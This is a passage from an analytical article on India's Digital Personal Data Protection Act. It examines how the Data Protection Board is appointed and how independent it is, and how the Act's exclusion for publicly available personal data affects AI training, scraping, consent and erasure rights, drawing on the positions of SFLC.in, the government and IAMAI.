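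SFLC.in's other concern was location tracking. The draft Rules allowed it mainly for school transport, but the final Rules add a general exemption for finding a child's real-time location in the interest of her safety. Under section 9(4), such exemptions can lift both the ban on tracking and the need for parental consent, and the Press Information Bureau confirms that "real-time safety" needs no consent. The safety purpose limits what a company may do with the data, but the maker of almost any family tracking app could claim that it exists for children's safety, so the conditions attached to the exemption will be very important.

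### Who chooses the regulator

In every version of the law, the central government appoints the regulator. The 2018 Bill put the Chief Justice of India or another Supreme Court judge on the committee that would recommend members. SFLC.in was still unhappy, because the government would set the terms of the officers who decided individual cases. The 2019 Bill removed the judge and left the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service, and the secretaries of the legal affairs department and MeitY. The 2022 draft and the Act both leave the whole process to rules.

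Under Rule 17, the same three officials again recommend the chairperson, together with two outside experts, according to Storyboard18's *Cabinet Secretary to head Search panel for India’s new data protection board*. A separate committee recommends the other members. The one change SFLC.in found from the draft is that nobody can now challenge either committee's work merely because it had a vacancy, whereas the draft protected only the committee for the chairperson. The officials could therefore probably go ahead with an expert's seat empty.

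SFLC.in objects to the government's role in choosing the Board because the law binds government agencies too. If a MeitY app leaked people's data, the Board would have to judge the ministry whose top official had helped choose its chairperson. In 2019 SFLC.in asked for judges on both the selection committee and the regulator. The Act requires only that one member be an expert in law, a requirement SFLC.in had found missing from the 2022 draft. Members serve two-year terms and the government decides whether to reappoint them, which gives a member who hopes for a second term a reason to treat a ministry leniently.

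The government responds that the Board will be independent in its work, whoever appoints it. Section 28 calls it an independent body and requires it to record its reasons and follow natural justice, and the government cannot remove a member without a hearing. The Press Information Bureau adds that people will be able to file and track complaints online, which should speed up decisions. SFLC.in welcomed the digital design in 2022 because it would help people far from Delhi.

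Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, told Deccan Herald in 2022 that the Board would be "purely adjudicatory" and that people could challenge its decisions in the High Courts. A body that only decides cases does a court's job, which makes its independence from the parties more important. The Act instead sends appeals to the Telecom Disputes Settlement and Appellate Tribunal. The High Courts keep their constitutional power to review what tribunals do, but that review is narrower than a full appeal.

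A person must take a grievance to the company before going to the Board. SFLC.in reports that the final Rule 14 gives companies up to 90 days to respond. The Press Information Bureau says the same limit applies to requests for access, correction and erasure, but section 13, under which the government sets the period, refers only to grievances. If SFLC.in's reading is right, a person whose access request goes unanswered must file a grievance and may then wait another 90 days before going to the Board.

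The Board does not yet have any members to receive complaints. The government established it on 13 November 2025 and set its size at four members, according to DPDP Wiki, a compliance vendor's reference site. Hindustan Times reported that the May 2026 advertisement was for a chairperson and four members and gave candidates 30 days to apply, so the government apparently intends to appoint five people in all.

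*India's Data Protection Board* (Chaudhary, 2026) describes a growing number of cases in which judges refer litigants to the Board, even though it exists only in law and its posts are empty. The bar on civil suits has been in force since the government created the Board. It probably blocks few suits for now, because it covers only matters within the Board's powers, and most of those powers start in May 2027. If the posts are still empty then, companies could argue that the civil courts must turn people away even though the Board cannot hear them.

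## Training AI on publicly available personal data

Section 3(c)(ii) of the Act excludes much of the data that AI developers collect from the web, so companies do not need consent under the Act to use it. The exclusion covers personal data that the data principal has herself "made or caused to be made publicly available", and data that someone else has published because a law in force in India required it. The section's only illustration in the text on India Code is of a person who reveals personal data on social media while blogging her views.

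The exclusion removes the need for consent and every other duty in the Act. A developer that copies a woman's public posts does not have to tell her, keep the copy secure or report a leak of it. The exclusion applies regardless of the size or purpose of the collection, so it covers both a recruiter who saves one profile and a company that copies fifty million. It also covers state bodies, so an agency could build a file on a critic from his public posts without needing a security exemption.

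Children also lose their special protection under the Act when they post publicly. A 15-year-old's public posts fall outside the Act, so its parental consent rule does not apply to them. When the data principal is a child, the Act's definition of that term includes her parents, so a photo of a baby that her mother posts on a public account is probably outside the Act too.

### From conditions to exclusion

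The earlier drafts kept public data under the law and relaxed only the need for consent. According to SFLC.in's *Ready Reckoner*, the 2018, 2019 and 2021 texts let companies process data without consent for "reasonable purposes", such as running a search engine on publicly available data, if they met five conditions. The 2022 draft covered the same purposes under "deemed consent" in the public interest and dropped the five conditions. SFLC.in saw this as weakening the checks on such processing.

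In 2023, Digital Watch's *AI platforms banned from processing publicly available personal data in India?* reported that a leaked version of the new Bill had removed the search engine exception, and inferred that generative AI platforms might not be allowed to use public data about Indians without explicit consent. The Act did remove that exception, along with the rest of the public-interest ground, but it also contains the exclusion for publicly available data. Darugar and Rajkotwala's *Publicly Available Data under the DPDP Act* points out that the Act gives no reason for this exclusion.

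The Act gives developers more freedom than earlier drafts did to use what a person published about herself. Using what others published about her is more restricted, because the Act dropped "reasonable purposes" as a ground for processing data and developers usually need consent instead.

### Four cases

The table shows how the exclusion applies to four things a developer might scrape. It covers training in India by a developer with no exemption, once the Act's main duties are in force, which should be from May 2027.

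| Data | Does the Act apply? | Does training need consent? | Can the person demand erasure under the Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's own public post | No | No | No |
| A friend's public photo of a non-user | Yes | Yes, from the person in the photo | Not directly, but she can complain to the Board |
| An official register that Indian law requires someone to publish | No | No | No |
| A leaked phone list | Yes | Yes, from each person on it | Not directly, but each person can complain to the Board |

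If someone posts a photo of a friend online, the Act covers the photo because the person it shows did not publish it. If she had asked for it to be posted, she would have "caused" its publication, and the exclusion for data that people make public themselves would apply. The person posting the photo doesn't need her consent because the Act exempts individuals acting for personal purposes, but that exemption doesn't cover a company training a model. None of the legitimate uses in section 7, which allow processing without consent, obviously fits commercial training either. Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* notes that scrapers have no practical way to identify and contact the people in their data to ask for consent.

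If the company trains on the photo anyway, she cannot use the right to erasure, because she neither consented nor volunteered the picture. The company's own duty to erase starts when she withdraws consent or when the purpose stated in a notice is over, and here there was no consent or notice. The Act therefore gives people a clearer right to erasure against a company that asked permission than against one that didn't. She can still complain to the company and then to the Board, which can issue binding directions. The Board could presumably order the company to delete the photo, but it is unclear whether its directions could extend to a model already trained on it.

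The Act exempts data in an official register only if the law requires that data to be published. If company law requires a registry to publish directors' names and a clerk also uploads their home phone numbers, the names are exempt but the Act still applies to the phone numbers. A register required only by foreign law does not qualify for the exemption.

The people on the leaked phone list did not publish their numbers, and no law required anyone else to, so a developer needs their consent. But the list might include a plumber who advertises his number on his own website. The exclusion refers to the data and does not mention particular copies of it, so the developer could argue that the plumber's number is outside the Act wherever it appears. The Act would still protect the numbers of people on the list who had not made theirs public.

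### Telling the cases apart

A scraping program collects a page without any record of how the information got there. A scraped wedding photo doesn't show whether the guest in it posted it herself, asked a friend to post it, or has no idea it is online. Storyboard18 (2025) reported that policy experts considered the test extremely difficult to apply to the massive, mixed datasets that developers scrape from the web. The Act requires a company to prove that it obtained consent, but does not specify who must prove that a person made her own data public.

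Even with a full history, some cases would be arguable. Darugar and Rajkotwala ask whether someone has "made" her posts public if the platform set her account to public and she never changed it. They want the Board to look for a meaningful choice. They also argue that the Act still covers other personal data when it is mixed with excluded data, so a developer with a million public posts and a thousand leaked phone numbers still has to follow the Act for the phone numbers.

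Developers may have to sort data by source, since company filings are fairly safe to use but a forum where people discuss their neighbours is risky. India Briefing advises companies to record where each dataset came from and why they think the exclusion covers it.

The Future of Privacy Forum also identified, but did not resolve, whether the exclusion still covers a post after its author deletes it. For example, a developer might copy a woman's post about her illness, and she might delete the post a month later. If the exclusion depends on whether she ever published the data, the developer can keep using its copy. If it depends on whether the data is still public, the Act starts to apply when she deletes the post, and the developer then needs her consent. The Act's illustration refers to someone who "has publicly made available" her data, which slightly favours the developer. Even if the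 Act did apply, she could not demand erasure, just as the non-user in the photo could not.

However, developers can't avoid the Act by scraping data before its main duties start in May 2027. The Act counts storage as processing, so a company that still holds the friend's photo then will be processing it under the Act.

### SFLC.in's letter on Meta AI

SFLC.in took up the issue when Meta launched its AI assistant, Meta AI, in India on WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and Messenger. On 9 July 2024, SFLC.in (2024) wrote to the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, urging the ministry to stop the rollout immediately. In the letter, Sugathan objected that Meta would train the assistant on public posts by users and non-users. He cited complaints in 11 European countries, a delay imposed by the Irish regulator and a Brazilian order suspending Meta's policy of training on personal data. He also wanted people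 to have a simple way to opt out, which he said EU law required and Indian law did not.

SFLC.in based its argument partly on timing, writing that the DPDP Act "awaits implementation" and that AI systems must not process user data en masse "in the absence of regulation". This suggests that the Act would fill the gap once it was in force. But section 3 excludes users' own public posts, so when it takes effect, the Act will not require Meta to get consent to use them or to offer an opt-out. The letter does not mention this exclusion, although Parliament had passed it eleven months earlier.

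SFLC.in may have meant only that the ministry should be careful while no general law was in force. It also relied on the Puttaswamy judgment, which does not depend on the Act, but it named no statute that would let the ministry halt a product on privacy grounds. The letter makes a stronger case for adding an opt-out to the Act than for waiting until the Act takes effect.

Sugathan made a stronger point to News18 about non-users. In remarks quoted in SFLC.in's *Meta AI Rollout Raises Privacy Concerns*, he gave the example of a friend who appears in a user's picture but does not use Meta's products. The Act will protect that friend, at least on paper. He also said that users' consent was mostly uninformed and hard to revoke. This matters only if Meta needs consent, which depends on the posts it uses. The letter refers to publicly available data, but Sugathan told News18 that the company collected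 text, photographs and captions, everything "except private messages". A post that only approved friends can see is probably not publicly available. If Meta trained on such posts after May 2027, the quality of its users' consent would matter.

According to Singh (2026), in *Consent That Was Never Asked*, Meta released Muse Image in July 2026, a tool that let anyone generate pictures of a person from that person's public Instagram photos. The tool included every public account by default, and Meta withdrew the feature after three days. Even if the Act had been fully in force, its exclusion for publicly available data would have applied to the photos that people had posted of themselves.

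In February 2025, SFLC.in published recommendations on a MeitY report about AI governance guidelines. In its introduction to the recommendations, SFLC.in welcomed the government's efforts to invite comments and did not mention training data.

### What the government and industry want

The government has told Parliament that the Act requires consent for scraping public posts. Junior IT minister Jitin Prasada took this position in the upper house in August 2024, according to Ayush Sahay, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Prasada repeated it on 7 February 2025, when a member asked how the government ensured that social media companies obtained informed consent before scraping. His written answer, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Web Scraping for Training AI Models* (2025), lists "web scraping of publicly available user data" among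 the activities for which organisations must obtain consent under the Act.

This is right about the friend's photo but wrong about a user's own post. Prasada did not mention the exclusion, and a minister's answer cannot override an Act. He also cited section 43 of the Information Technology Act, which penalises unauthorised access to computer systems. Sahay objects in the IAPP article that the section does not address the scraping of pages that anyone can open.

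Some lawyers have overstated the exclusion. JSA (2024), an Indian law firm, wrote that the exclusion allowed "unrestricted use" of publicly available data for training. The Internet and Mobile Association of India (IAMAI) evidently disagrees. In August 2025 it told MeitY that AI companies could not realistically check whether people had shared all their public data voluntarily, partly because others republish it, according to Business Today's *IAMAI seeks exemption for AI firms from certain data privacy rules* (2025).

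IAMAI asked the government to amend the Act. In the meantime, it wanted an exemption under section 17(5) for companies that process personal data solely to train or fine-tune AI models, according to Storyboard18's *IAMAI raises concerns over DPDP Act clause impacting AI model training*. Its members Reliance Jio, a telecoms company, and Culver Max Entertainment, a broadcaster, had different views, according to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*.

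An exemption would spare developers from tracing where data came from, but it would also remove the protection that the Act gives the friend in the photo. The government could, for example, grant a narrower exemption that drops the need for consent but keeps the duty to store data securely. In the IAPP article, Sahay proposes similar temporary relief for start-ups and researchers who keep data secure and limit what they use it for. Section 17 takes effect in May 2027 and its five-year limit appears to run from that date, so the government could grant exemptions until May 2032.

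The government does not appear to have granted IAMAI's request. The AI governance guidelines of November 2025 left exemptions for training on public data to be settled as the Act is implemented, according to JSA (2025). In September 2026, India Briefing found that the exclusion still had no separate rule for AI training datasets. Hindustan Times' *Govt rolls out data-sharing framework to boost AI training while protecting privacy* (2026) reports that MeitY's secretary, S. Krishnan, launched a handbook on sharing data for AI training on 31 October. A handbook cannot change which data the Act covers, but a new law could, and Nadkarni (2026) reports in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* that Krishnan said in July that the government would begin drafting AI regulation.

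### Objections to the exclusion

Singh accepts that someone who posts publicly gives up the claim that the post was private, but objects to what developers can do with many posts at once. For example, a woman might mention a clinic, a bus route and a political rally over several years, and a model could combine these posts into a profile of her health, movements and politics that she never meant to publish. Singh would require large developers to publish a summary of their training data, and would let people object through the Board to the use of particular posts. Academic and non-commercial projects would be exempt from the heavier duties.

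Kaur and Thakare argue that the exclusion is too vague and too broad to pass the test in the Puttaswamy judgment. This is harder to argue than the case against the security exemption, because the exclusion mostly leaves private companies unregulated and does not itself authorise the state to intrude on anyone. Darugar and Rajkotwala, more cautiously, think the Board could read "made publicly available" narrowly, but that only Parliament could limit training on data that clearly falls within the exclusion.

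Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a developer needs a lawful basis to process even publicly available personal data. Singh reports that the European Data Protection Board confirmed this for generative AI scraping in guidelines adopted in July 2026. Singapore waives consent for publicly available data but keeps its other data protection duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. India's own drafts before 2023 took an approach similar to Singapore's.

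Copyright law may not protect people's posts from training either. Nadkarni reports that on 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI an interim order against OpenAI. The court found, at that preliminary stage, that storing ANI's articles to train language models fell within the fair-dealing exception to copyright.

### Training on data that the Act covers

Developers may be able to use the friend's photo without consent if they are doing research. Section 17(2)(b) exempts processing from the Act if it is necessary for research, archiving or statistics and the data is not used to make a decision "specific to a Data Principal". Under Rule 16, the processing must also meet the standards in the Second Schedule to the Rules (EY, 2025). The Act does not limit the exemption to universities, but Darugar and Rajkotwala doubt that much commercial training would qualify, because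 companies build these models for products that rank, score or profile people.

The exemption's wording is ambiguous. Suppose a lender trains a model on thousands of borrowers' repayment records and then uses it to reject a new applicant. The lender has made a decision about the applicant but not about the borrowers in the training data. If "a Data Principal" means anyone, the lender may lose the exemption. It could argue that it rejected her on the basis of her own data, not the borrowers'.

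Start-ups have less to gain from an exemption under section 17(3) than they might expect, because it would not lift the need for consent.

The largest developers may face extra duties if the government designates them as significant data fiduciaries. Rule 13 would then require them to check that their algorithmic software is not likely to put data principals' rights at risk. When the rule was in draft, JNU, a public university in Delhi, recommended a similar standard for the state's own processing. The check should help people whose data the Act covers, but it does little for someone worried about her own public posts, because the Act gives her no rights over them.

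Developers can also train abroad. If a company trains a chatbot overseas on the leaked phone list and never offers it, or anything connected with it, in India, the company has no duties under the Act to the people on the list. If it sells the chatbot to Indian customers from the start, the training is probably connected with that offer. If it enters the Indian market two years later, it could argue that the training was unconnected because it had not yet planned to sell there.
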